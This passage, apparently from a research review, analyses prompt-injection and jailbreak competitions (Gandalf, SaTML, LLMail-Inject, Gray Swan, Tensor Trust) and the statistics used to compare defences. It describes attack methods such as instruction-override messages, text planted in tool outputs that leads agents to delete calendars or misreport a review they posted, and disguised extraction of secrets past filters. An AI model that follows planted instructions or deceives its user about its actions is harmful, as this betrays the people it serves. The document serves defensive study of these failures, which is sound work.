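The gap between the tasks first appeared on the level with the weak prompt. In each task, between 86% and 89% of players passed the tutorial, but 62.4% of all open-ended players beat the next level, compared with 38.4% for the wizard chatbot and 25.6% for the summariser. These percentages pool the three models, which slightly exaggerates the differences. After 23 October the software assigned both the open-ended task and GPT-3.5 Turbo less often, so open-ended players were more likely than other players to have had GPT-3.5 Turbo, generally the easiest target. The table gives separate averages for each model, which avoids most of this problem.

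It is harder to say why the narrow tasks were safer, because the tasks also differed in their exact instructions and filters. On the wizard chatbot's word-filter level, the software blocked any message that didn't contain the word "wizard". Players may also have found summaries duller and gone back to the ordinary game sooner, which would have reduced the number of levels they solved.

The kind of attack that worked also changed. After adjusting for the model and level, Pfister and colleagues found that telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked about half the time against the summariser but about a fifth of the time against the open-ended assistant. The assistant already treats a player's message as a request, whereas the summariser is supposed to treat it as text to summarise, so an attacker first has to get the summariser to follow the message as an instruction. A developer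 who narrows a product's task should therefore expect different attacks as well as fewer successful ones.

### What a defence costs ordinary users

A chatbot that refuses every message has an attacker failure rate of 100%, so Pfister and colleagues pair that rate with a session completion rate, the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. They combine the two in one score:

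score = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, for a developer who cares only about security, to 1, for a developer who cares only about users. The right value depends on the product, so the trial can't determine it.

Nobody uses Gandalf as an ordinary customer would, so the researchers had to get harmless prompts elsewhere. They took 1,000 from a public collection of chatbot conversations and wrote 60 more that were meant to trigger the defences despite being harmless, such as a request for advice on protecting passwords. They ran both sets through the open-ended version of each level.

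| False alarms | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prompt, ordinary prompts | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Combined defence, ordinary prompts | 11.0% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Strong prompt, borderline prompts | 20.0% | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Combined defence, borderline prompts | 42.0% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

The choice of harmless prompts affects these rates more than the choice between the two newer models. A cookery assistant would probably have rates like those for ordinary prompts, while a company's IT help desk, whose users often ask about passwords, might have rates closer to those for borderline prompts. The borderline figures are rough because they come from at most 60 prompts. For GPT-4 with the combined defence, the 95% interval is 16% to 40%.

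Even a 2% false alarm rate can inconvenience many ordinary users when attacks are rare. If one session in a thousand is an attack and each session contains one prompt, a defence with that rate will refuse about 20 ordinary users for every attacker it faces.

Even when GPT-4 didn't refuse, the strong prompt changed how it answered questions that had nothing to do with the password. Its median reply was about 15% shorter than without any defence. Pfister and colleagues take this as a sign of lower quality, though shorter replies aren't always worse.

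They measured none of these costs for the narrow tasks. A wizard chatbot is supposed to decline to discuss tax, but a real product with a narrow purpose could refuse questions it was meant to answer.

### Combining defences

Few people beat the final level. Pfister and colleagues put the share at 2.9% for the open-ended assistant, 6.3% for the summariser and 6.4% for the wizard chatbot. They describe these as shares of the people who played the level, but the numbers match the share of all players who beat the final level divided by the share who beat the three middle levels. For the open-ended assistant, 24.4% of all players beat the three middle levels and 0.7% beat the final one, and 0.7 divided by 24.4 is 2.9%. The other two percentages work out the same way.

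People who attacked the final level did better than the 2.9% figure suggests. With GPT-4 and the open-ended assistant, 22% of sessions on that level succeeded. Both figures could be right if most players who finished the middle levels left without sending the final one a prompt. In that case, of the players who unlocked the final level, 2.9% beat it, and much of the shortfall comes from players losing interest.

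The researchers avoided this problem by replaying old attacks to measure what combining defences adds. They took the last prompt from each middle-level session in the open-ended and wizard tasks, dropped duplicates and prompts that the weak prompt alone would block, and sent the rest to all three middle levels. Only 14.5% of these attacks triggered all three defences. The defences evidently caught different attacks, so together they caught far more than any one did alone.

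How to combine them is a separate decision. A developer can block a message when any of the three defences objects, or only when all of them do. The first rule stopped 87% of the replayed attacks and refused 38% of the borderline harmless prompts. The second stopped 15% and refused 1%. Putting these numbers into the score gives:

| Weight on users (λ) | Block if any objects | Block if all object | Best rule found |
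|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The strict rule scores better than the lenient one until the weight λ reaches about 0.66. For middle values of λ, a rule between the two scores better than either. Pfister and colleagues searched all 256 possible rules for combining three yes-or-no verdicts, and there were few borderline prompts, so part of the winning rule's lead may be luck.

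The replay also measured refusals rather than stolen passwords. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, so a reply that politely changed the subject counted as a successful attack even though the password was safe. This happened often enough with GPT-4o, a newer model, that they warned against treating its unblocked replies as leaks.

### Cutting off persistent attackers

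Successful attackers have usually failed several times first, so a defence can stop some of them by ending the session after a set number of blocked messages. Pfister and colleagues tested this on sessions in which the player had found the password and none of the defences would have caught the final prompt. They reran every prompt from these sessions and counted how many the combined defence would have blocked. Ending the session after three blocks would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

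A cut-off also penalises ordinary users, some far more than others. If a user sends ten prompts to GPT-4o mini behind the combined defence, the chance of three or more false alarms is about 0.1% at the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts (2.2%) and about 67% at the rate for borderline prompts (32.2%). This calculation, like the paper's, assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice, they probably cluster in the sessions of people whose work involves passwords or codes, so some users would be cut off repeatedly while most would never notice the rule.

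The 75% is probably too high for attackers who know about the rule. Being blocked had no consequences for the players in the replay, so they had no reason to avoid it. Someone facing a real cut-off could open a new account or try more cautious attacks first. To measure the effect properly, Lakera would have to put the cut-off into the game and let players adapt to it.

### The SaTML contest

Lakera wrote all of Gandalf's defences, but in the contest at the 2024 SaTML conference the players wrote them, and every team had a reason to make its own as strong as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues registered 163 teams and gave each $20 of credit for running the models.

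In the defence phase, teams protected a random six-character secret placed in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 2. A defence could have three parts, each limited to 512 characters: extra instructions in the system prompt, a Python program that edited the model's replies, and a prompt telling a language model how to edit them again. A team could enter one defence for each model.

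The organisers then tested whether the defended models still worked, using exam-style questions from two existing benchmarks and some conversations of their own. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences, which came from 39 teams. The thresholds were lenient, so the 28 rejections suggest that it is tempting to protect a secret by making the model less useful. However, exam questions resemble Gandalf's ordinary prompts more than its borderline ones, so a defence could pass this test and still refuse many innocent questions about codes.

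The attack phase had two overlapping parts. In reconnaissance, teams could talk to any defence as much as they liked, with a different secret each time. In evaluation, the secret stayed fixed, teams had ten guesses, and every new conversation cost points. A team that extracted a secret scored:

(1,050 − 50 × conversations used + speed bonus) × 0.85ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of teams that had broken the defence, and the bonus was up to 200 points for being among the first to break it. A team that broke a defence first, using three conversations, scored (1,050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795 points, if only one other team ever broke it. Each further break lowered the value for everyone who had broken that defence. A defence that ten teams had broken was worth about a fifth as much as an unbroken one, so good attackers had a strong reason to go after the best defences. Defenders were ranked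 by how few teams broke their defences.

The attack phase produced 137,063 conversations from 65 teams, and 35 of those teams extracted at least one secret. All 44 defences were broken at least once.

Only 5,461 conversations, or 4%, succeeded. However, there were 1,186 pairings in which a team attacked a particular defence, and the team got the secret at least once in 610 of them, so attackers failed in 49% of pairings. Teams averaged about 116 conversations per pairing, so they could fail many times before succeeding.

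Attackers broke every defence, but this is limited evidence of how strong each one was, because an average of 27 teams attacked each. Even if a defence could stop 90% of teams, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 27 would break it, assuming the teams' results were independent. The result does show that prompts and short filters of this kind don't reliably keep a secret from determined attackers. To tell strong defences from weak ones, a researcher would have to compare the share of attacking teams that broke each one.

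All three winning defences planted false secrets in the system prompt as decoys. Attackers learned to spot these decoys because the same ones kept appearing. Two of the three winning defence teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for attack. Debenedetti and colleagues report that participants often guessed correctly that other teams would build defences like their own. The 44 defences were therefore not independent ideas, and an attack method that beat one often needed only adjustment to beat others.

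Some filters helped the attackers by changing a defence's reply when the exact secret appeared in the output. A team could then check whether it had the real secret without using a scored guess. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that filtering will probably fail in general. In this game, the defender knew the exact six characters to look for, and attackers still extracted them in disguised form. A company would find it harder to filter out something less clearly defined, such as other customers' data.

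Another of their conclusions, that longer conversations are more successful, needs careful interpretation. Conversations with four or more messages from the attacker succeeded about 10% of the time, against about 3% for those with one. Long conversations may weaken a model's defences, and some winning teams said that opening with innocent questions helped. But people also keep talking when a conversation is going well and start a new one after a flat refusal, which alone would make long conversations look more effective.

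The comparison between models has a similar weakness. Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at following instructions. Team Hestia argued that GPT-3.5 Turbo took longer to break but could then carry out more complicated disguises that got past the filters. That may well be true, but no one assigned teams to models at random or matched the defences written for each.

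### LLMail-Inject

In LLMail-Inject, the contest in hijacking an email assistant, the organisers chose the defences. Most were methods that developers had already proposed or were selling. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists five set-ups:

- Prompt Shields, a Microsoft classifier that reads incoming text for signs of an attack
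- TaskTracker, a classifier that examines the model's internal state for signs that the email has changed its task
- a language model acting as a judge
- Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions
- all of these together

Each set-up protected two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. The scenarios varied in how many emails the assistant read, where the attacker's email appeared among them, whether the assistant would retrieve it by default, and whether the attacker also had to steal data from the inbox. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. There were 40 levels, which implies four scenarios.

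The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 with $10,000 in prizes. Teams earned bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others solved, which again drew strong teams towards strong defences. Microsoft counted 621 participants in 224 teams and 370,724 submissions, each an email sent to one level. Abdelnabi and colleagues count 839 participants, 292 teams and 461,640 submissions over both phases, so anyone calculating the share of teams that beat a defence has to check which team total applies.

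The two best teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two solved 35. Each of the five set-ups guarded eight levels, so the top two teams must have solved at least half the levels in every set-up, including the one that combined all the defences. The winner was one person, and the runners-up, from the security company Trend Micro, said their experience of building injection detectors had given them an early advantage. Newcomers might have taken far longer to produce the same emails, but none of these defences stopped the best attackers in every scenario.

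The second phase opened on 13 March 2025 with 24 levels and $6,000 in prizes. Microsoft reused two of the scenarios but strengthened the defences. It added a blocklist meant to catch emails that had succeeded in the first phase and paraphrases of them, and it cleaned the incoming text. It also updated both classifiers and the judge, and reworded the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the model from obeying emails.

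Abdelnabi and colleagues report that no team in the second phase got past the full stack of defences on GPT-4o mini, a better result than any defence achieved in the SaTML contest. The second phase drew about 91,000 submissions, but that is only roughly 3,800 per level, so the evidence is thinner than the total suggests. If a level receives 3,800 independent submissions and none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 0.08% (using the standard rule for zero events, three divided by the number of submissions). But submissions from the same team resemble each other, so the real limit is higher, and an attacker with more time or a new idea might still get through.

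It is also impossible to tell from the two phases which improvement helped, because Microsoft changed the defences together and the contest conditions changed too. The second phase was shorter, offered less money and attracted fewer submissions, while some of its players had months of practice. A drop in successes could come from the new blocklist, the new classifiers, the reworded prompts or weaker incentives. The organisers could have separated these effects by keeping some of the old defences running in the second phase and randomly assigning teams to the old or new versions.

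LLMail-Inject also limited what attackers could learn. The winner told Microsoft that a real attacker would first test emails on their own account and read the assistant's replies. Players couldn't do that, although they knew which defence they faced.

### What the three designs can show

| | Gandalf trial | SaTML contest | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the defences | Lakera | Competing teams | The organisers |
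| What decided who attacked what | Random assignment of model, task and order of middle levels | The attackers' choice | The attackers' choice |
| What attackers knew about a defence | A hint | Whatever they could work out | Which methods it used |
| How the organisers checked the cost to users | Harmless prompts, run separately | A test before a defence could enter | Real emails, run separately |

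Only the Gandalf trial can support a claim that one condition caused more failures than another, and mainly when the conditions differ in the type of task. Its weakness is that most attackers were casual visitors with nothing to gain, and many left after a few prompts. Attackers in the contests kept going for weeks, but they chose where to spend their effort, so a level may have few successes only because teams expected it to be hard and avoided it.

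LLMail-Inject's grid of levels partly corrects for differences in skill between teams. A team could attack the same scenario and model behind each of the five defences, so a researcher can compare that team's results across defences. The order in which teams tried the levels can still affect the comparison, since an email that worked on one level was often a starting point for the next. In SaTML, nearly every defence differed from the others in several ways at once, so even a comparison within one team can't show which part of a defence mattered.

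These differences largely explain why the results seem to conflict. On Gandalf's open-ended task, a strong prompt alone stopped 82% to 93% of the people who tried it. At SaTML, more elaborate defences all failed against at least one attacker. A shop whose chatbot guards a discount code can reasonably use the Gandalf figure, because most of its attackers will be curious customers and one leaked code costs little. A company whose assistant can read confidential email has to plan for attackers like the person who solved 36 levels.

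## Paid competitions against frontier models

SaTML and LLMail-Inject each tested many defences on two models. Gray Swan's first competition instead tested 22 models, and its second tested 13. The first paper's overall success rate of 12.7% can't be compared directly with the second paper's range of 0.5% to 8.5%, because the rates have different denominators.

### The first competition

The first competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models came from those three companies and from Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral, and some were not yet on sale. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times.

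Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some rules and simulated tools, and gave the player a behavior to elicit from it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* sorts these behaviors into leaking confidential information, adopting a harmful objective, producing prohibited content and taking a prohibited action. In one scenario, the player had to get an agent working as a medical clerk, with access to 100 patients' records, to reveal another patient's details.

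In that scenario, the player chatted with the agent directly. In others, the player filled in one field of the content that a tool returned. In one of these, the field was the personal summary in a job application. The hiring agent was instructed to give applicants without the required experience at most 5 out of 10, and the player needed a score of at least 8. In another, the field was the description of a local event, and the player had to make a scheduling agent delete all its user's calendar entries for 2025.

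Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned automated tools, according to the rules on its page. Players also had to keep working attacks private until 30 days after the competition closed, and they risked disqualification if they tried to identify a model. The log therefore mostly records individuals writing attacks by hand, whereas a criminal could use software and buy or borrow techniques.

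Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for examples of agents refusing harmless requests. But its model ranking counts only attacks, so a model that refused too much could rank higher than it deserved.

### The second competition

Every attack in the second competition was indirect. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Eighteen involved agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping and healthcare, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operated a screen. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, two Amazon Nova models, and four with downloadable weights (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign). Developers have since replaced most of these models.

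The harmful action was always similar to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker places text in the comment field of an existing review, and the attack succeeds if the assistant posts one star but tells the user it posted five.

Attackers could see the conversation so far, the action they had to cause, and which tools the agent had already used, but not the full definitions of those tools. The agent then worked for a single turn, so the attacker couldn't persuade it over several messages within one attempt, but could read the result and try again with a new text.

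Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch off any separate filters they normally place around their models, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. The rates are therefore for models with less protection than many products have.

### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

The table shows how much the rate depends on the total. The main results exclude four pilot scenarios, which leaves 37.

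| Second competition | Total | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, all models | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Submissions, all models | 67,634 | 8,648 | 12.8% |
| Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | About 1,700 | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 37 | 100% |
| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | About 60 | 0.5% |
| Scenarios broken on Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 13 | 35% |

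The rate per attempt shows how often these players' texts worked. The rate per submission is less useful for judging a model, because players screened their attempts before submitting them. If they had submitted only texts they were sure would work, that rate would have approached 100% without any agent behaving differently.

The share of scenarios broken is closer to what a company worries about when one breach is enough to cause harm, but it depends on how many attempts players make. Opus 4.5 received an average of about 324 attempts per scenario. With ten attempts per scenario, players would probably have broken fewer than 13 scenarios, and with 10,000 they might have broken more. The share should therefore be reported with the number of attempts, and a comparison between two models requires similar numbers for both.

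### What the 12.7% divides by

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* defines its attack success rate as successes divided by user sessions, but doesn't give the number of sessions. Sessions can't be the same as attempts, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is a rate of about 3.4%, which doesn't match the results the paper reports. The model-by-model counts that Gray Swan published in May 2025 add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.46%, and the highest rate for any single model was 6.49%.

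The paper's own breakdown supports the same conclusion. It lists rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. A rate for all attempts would have to fall between these two, but 3.46% is below both.

At a 12.7% success rate, 62,137 successes imply about 489,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 chats each. A session may be a run of chats by one player with one model. Alternatively, the 12.7% may be a rate per submission, which would closely match the second competition, where players made 4.0 attempts per submission and succeeded in 12.8% of submissions. The figure could also be an average of separate rates for each scenario, which would be higher than the overall rate if players concentrated their attempts on the hard scenarios. The submission reading seems most likely, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

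The Decoder reported that attacks succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, which most people would take to mean one attempt in eight. Zou, the paper's lead author, gave the rate as one violation in 25 chats in a talk about the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*. That is much closer to the one in 29 that the published counts give.

About 97 in 100 attempts failed, but the best players, who had a month to try, seem to have eventually broken almost every scenario on almost every model. For its leaderboard, Gray Swan counted how many different combinations of scenario and model each player had broken. Five players tied on 924, which is exactly 21 × 44, so they had probably broken all 44 scenarios on all but one of the 22 models (two models joined late). Gray Swan then ranked those five by speed.

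### Risk over repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, with *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after ten attempts, 39% after 100 (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and 99% after 1,000.

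The competition's results show that this calculation can be badly wrong. With 324 attempts per scenario, the formula gives an 80% chance of breaking each one, so players should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort could explain some of the gap, since players were less likely to break scenarios that few of them tried. The rest is probably because some scenarios were much harder than others, which a single average *p* doesn't account for.

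Suppose Opus 4.5 had no weakness in the 24 unbroken scenarios, and attempts on the other 13 succeeded 1.4% of the time. The average success rate would still be 0.5%. But an attacker who made 100 attempts on one of the 37 scenarios, chosen at random, would have about a 27% chance of success, not 39%, and that chance could never exceed 35%, however many attempts they made. This is an extreme case, because a scenario with no recorded success may still have a weakness that nobody found.

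Attempts also fail together because they are similar. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. If the model reliably recognises a text, sending 100 lightly edited versions of it is closer to one attempt than to 100.

Anthropic has measured the risk over repeated attempts instead of calculating it. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model. With extended reasoning on and safeguards off, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt and practically 100% long before the 200th. With safeguards on, the success rate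 by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

Dependence between attempts can also raise the risk, because attackers learn. For several models in the second competition, successes began to come faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that players had found effective strategies and were reusing them. A success rate measured before such a discovery would underestimate the rate after it.

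Over the whole contest, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts. The total includes repeated wins on scenarios that players had already broken, so it doesn't show that they were still finding ways into new ones. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes the overall rise as a sign that more effort always produces more successful attacks, which is fair only as a description of the total.

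### Which models resisted attack

Anthropic's models had the lowest failure rates in both competitions. In the first competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 1.47% of chats with extended reasoning and 1.61% without, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.85% and GPT-4o at 2.41%. The highest rates were 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 6.23% for Mistral's Pixtral Large. In the second, Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 in 1.3%, compared with 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

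The two lists don't establish a trend, because the competitions had different tasks and rules. An attacker in the first could send several messages in one chat, while each attempt in the second was a single planted text that had to succeed without the user noticing.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its capability does. The Claude results fit that conclusion well, but the OpenAI results from the first competition fit it less well, ranging from 2.41% for GPT-4o to 4.75% for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so outsiders can't place them in a family.

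The researchers tested whether attack success was related to capability by comparing the success rate per attack attempt on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that stronger models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.55 to be significant. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with no link or a fairly strong one, but not with a very strong one. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

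Within a model family, larger or more capable models were not always more robust. Among the three Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were more robust. But GPT-4.5, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, had a failure rate of 2.58%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

Extra reasoning gave no consistent benefit either. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly worse at its high setting than at its default (4.75% against 4.23%), and the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was small enough that a few very active players could account for it.

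### Direct and indirect attacks

Indirect attacks did much better than direct ones in the first competition, whatever the denominator was:

| Goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a harmful objective | 7.0% | – |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

One plausible reason is that developers had trained models for years to be wary of users but had given less attention to text that arrives through a tool. Part of the gap probably also comes from the attackers' goals, which differed between the direct and indirect scenarios and were not equally hard. For instance, making the insulin seller knowingly overcharge was harder than getting a high score for a weak job application. A cleaner test would use the same agent and the same forbidden goal, and vary only where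 the attacker's text appears.

The 27.1% also isn't comparable with the second competition's 3.2%, so the two figures don't show that models became eight times as safe against indirect attacks. The first figure almost certainly isn't a rate per attempt, and the second competition counted an attack only if the agent also concealed it.

In the second competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on agents operating a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and suggest that these scenarios looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, more artificial scenarios may exaggerate how easily an agent fails in real use. Success rates also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

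### From a competition to a product

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as measures of a model's security in real deployment, because of the attackers' inside knowledge and the uneven spread of effort across models and strategies. They are more confident about the order of the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that helped with the analysis, also uses the results to compare models. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, it argues that such comparisons can help customers choose, and that human players are a better guide than a fixed list of attacks because they adapt to their target.

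*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge that gave attackers much less help and had a very different result. Anyone could email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The emails were not independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If they had been, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%.

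The assistant also had instructions not to reply to email, so attackers learned almost nothing from a failure. For a while it read emails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it suspicious of the rest. It noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. The challenge suggests that feedback and inside knowledge may help an attacker a lot, but it doesn't isolate their effect from that of the choice of model or the other conditions.

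Even with a reliable success rate per attempt, a company would need to know how many attacks to expect, because the rate applies to attacks and not to everything an agent reads. Dziemian considers 0.5% a significant risk because an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, but the risk depends on how many of those texts are attacks. If an agent reads 1,000 emails a day and one is an attack as good as the average competition attempt, a 0.5% rate means about one success every 200 days. That might be intolerable for a company that handles payments, but it would probably be acceptable for an agent that only sorts newsletters.

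### The 2026 arena and current models

Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, the website that hosts these competitions, on 20 October 2026. The opening contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026) described the contest in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* on the opening day, before there were any results.

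Changed conditions will complicate comparisons with earlier rounds. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that every model on the public site has guardrails. If those guardrails include the outside filters that were off in the second competition, a lower success rate could come from the filters rather than from better models.

The attackers are changing as well. When the Arena opened in September 2024, its best player was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules, and players could usually break even the most resistant models within about a day. Fredrikson said that attacking agents now takes more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A drop in successful attacks could partly reflect this smaller pool of attackers.

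Most published results for newer models come from benchmarks. Gray Swan built one from attacks that had worked in its first competition. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, a single attempt on that benchmark succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against the later Claude Mythos Preview. After 100 attempts, the success rate against Mythos Preview was still near zero, though it would have been about 10% if the attempts had been independent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

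The 18% for Opus 4.6 on the benchmark isn't directly comparable to Opus 4.5's 0.5% failure rate in the competition, because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already beaten some model, while the competition's total includes every failed attempt.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers even newer models, using private benchmarks and attacks from the Arena. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These attempts are jailbreaks, so the figures don't directly measure whether a planted email could hijack either model.

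Given these results, the first paper's conclusion that robustness was improving only slowly seems out of date, at least for known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) goes further and states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests of robustness. Those results don't show how the models would do against people inventing new attacks, which a live contest is meant to test. Gray Swan could enter an old model such as Claude Opus 4.5 in each new round, under an alias and with its original settings, to help separate the effect of better models from that of weaker attackers and stronger filters. If players still broke the old model about as often as before, a lower rate for the new models would be much easier to interpret.

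## From game logs to benchmarks, and whether results carry over

A contest takes weeks and needs a prize fund, but afterwards a developer can run the winning attacks on any new model. Researchers therefore turn game logs into benchmarks. They discard most of each log, and their rules for choosing attacks affect which models look weak.

### The Tensor Trust funnel

Toyer and colleagues built two benchmarks from the first release of Tensor Trust's log, in November 2023. One tests hijacking, in which an attack makes the model grant access directly, and the other tests extraction, in which it makes the model reveal the access code.

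The researchers began with 39,371 distinct defences. Many were nearly identical or relied on quirks of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in the game at the time. They dropped near-duplicates and defences with long access codes. They then tried the correct code on three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2) and kept a defence only if at least two of them granted access. This left 3,839 defences.

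The researchers counted an attack as a suspected hijack if it did not contain the access code, had broken into at least one account, and had been used against more than one. They excluded texts used only once because they assumed these would not transfer to other defences. They found 1,586 suspected hijacks, about 2% of the distinct texts in the log. For extraction, they used messages that seemed to have stolen an access code.

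They then paired attacks with defences at random, ran each pair on the three reference models, and kept it only if the attack succeeded on at least two. Finally, they removed unsuitable pairs by hand, such as those in which an attack meant to extract the code happened to hijack the model.

| First release | Hijacking | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the log | 126,808 | 126,808 |
| Distinct suspected attacks | 1,586 | 2,326 |
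| Final pairs of attack and defence | 775 | 569 |

The 775 pairs combine attacks and defences that players wrote, but they are not records of events in the game. The 1,586 attacks and 3,839 defences can be paired in about 6.1 million ways, and most of these pairs probably never occurred in play. The labels come from the researchers' own runs, so the benchmarks avoid some of the game's labelling errors, such as counting the message that steals a code as a failure.

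The later release has 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences, and includes play against Claude Instant and PaLM. Toyer and colleagues state that they drew both benchmarks from roughly the first 127,000 attacks, all of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 775 pairs were not chosen from the full release.

### Why the reference models look weak

Adversarial filtering keeps only the test items that fool chosen models. It removes attacks that would fail on almost every model and so do little to distinguish between models. But it lowers the scores of the models used for filtering.

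These are some of the results on the hijacking benchmark:

| Model | Role | Attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reference | 18.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | Reference | 45.9% | 77.6% |
| PaLM 2 | Reference | 10.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | Held out | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude 2 | Held out | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Held out | 50.1% | 45.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B | Held out | 41.1% | 63.7% |

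Every pair had beaten at least two of the three reference models, so at most one could resist it. Apart from small changes between runs, the models' scores therefore can't add up to more than 100%, or average more than 33%, however robust the models are. They add up to 74.5%, an average of about 25%. If the final test gave the same results as the filtering, about a quarter of the pairs beat all three models.

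Suppose four equally robust models each resist a random half of all attacks. A researcher uses three of them as references and keeps the attacks that beat at least two. The reference models resist 25% of the remaining attacks on average, while the fourth still resists 50%. It looks twice as robust only because the researcher didn't use it to filter the attacks. With real attacks the gap would usually be smaller, because an attack that beats two models is more likely than average to beat a third.

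Toyer and colleagues grey out the reference models in their results tables for this reason. A reader can compare GPT-4 with Claude 2, but the gap between GPT-4's 84.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 18.4% exaggerates OpenAI's progress. The test was not neutral even for the held-out models, because players had developed all the attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Toyer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well partly because it was more resistant to known weaknesses of GPT-3.5. Another company's model might have had weaknesses that players attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo would not have looked for.

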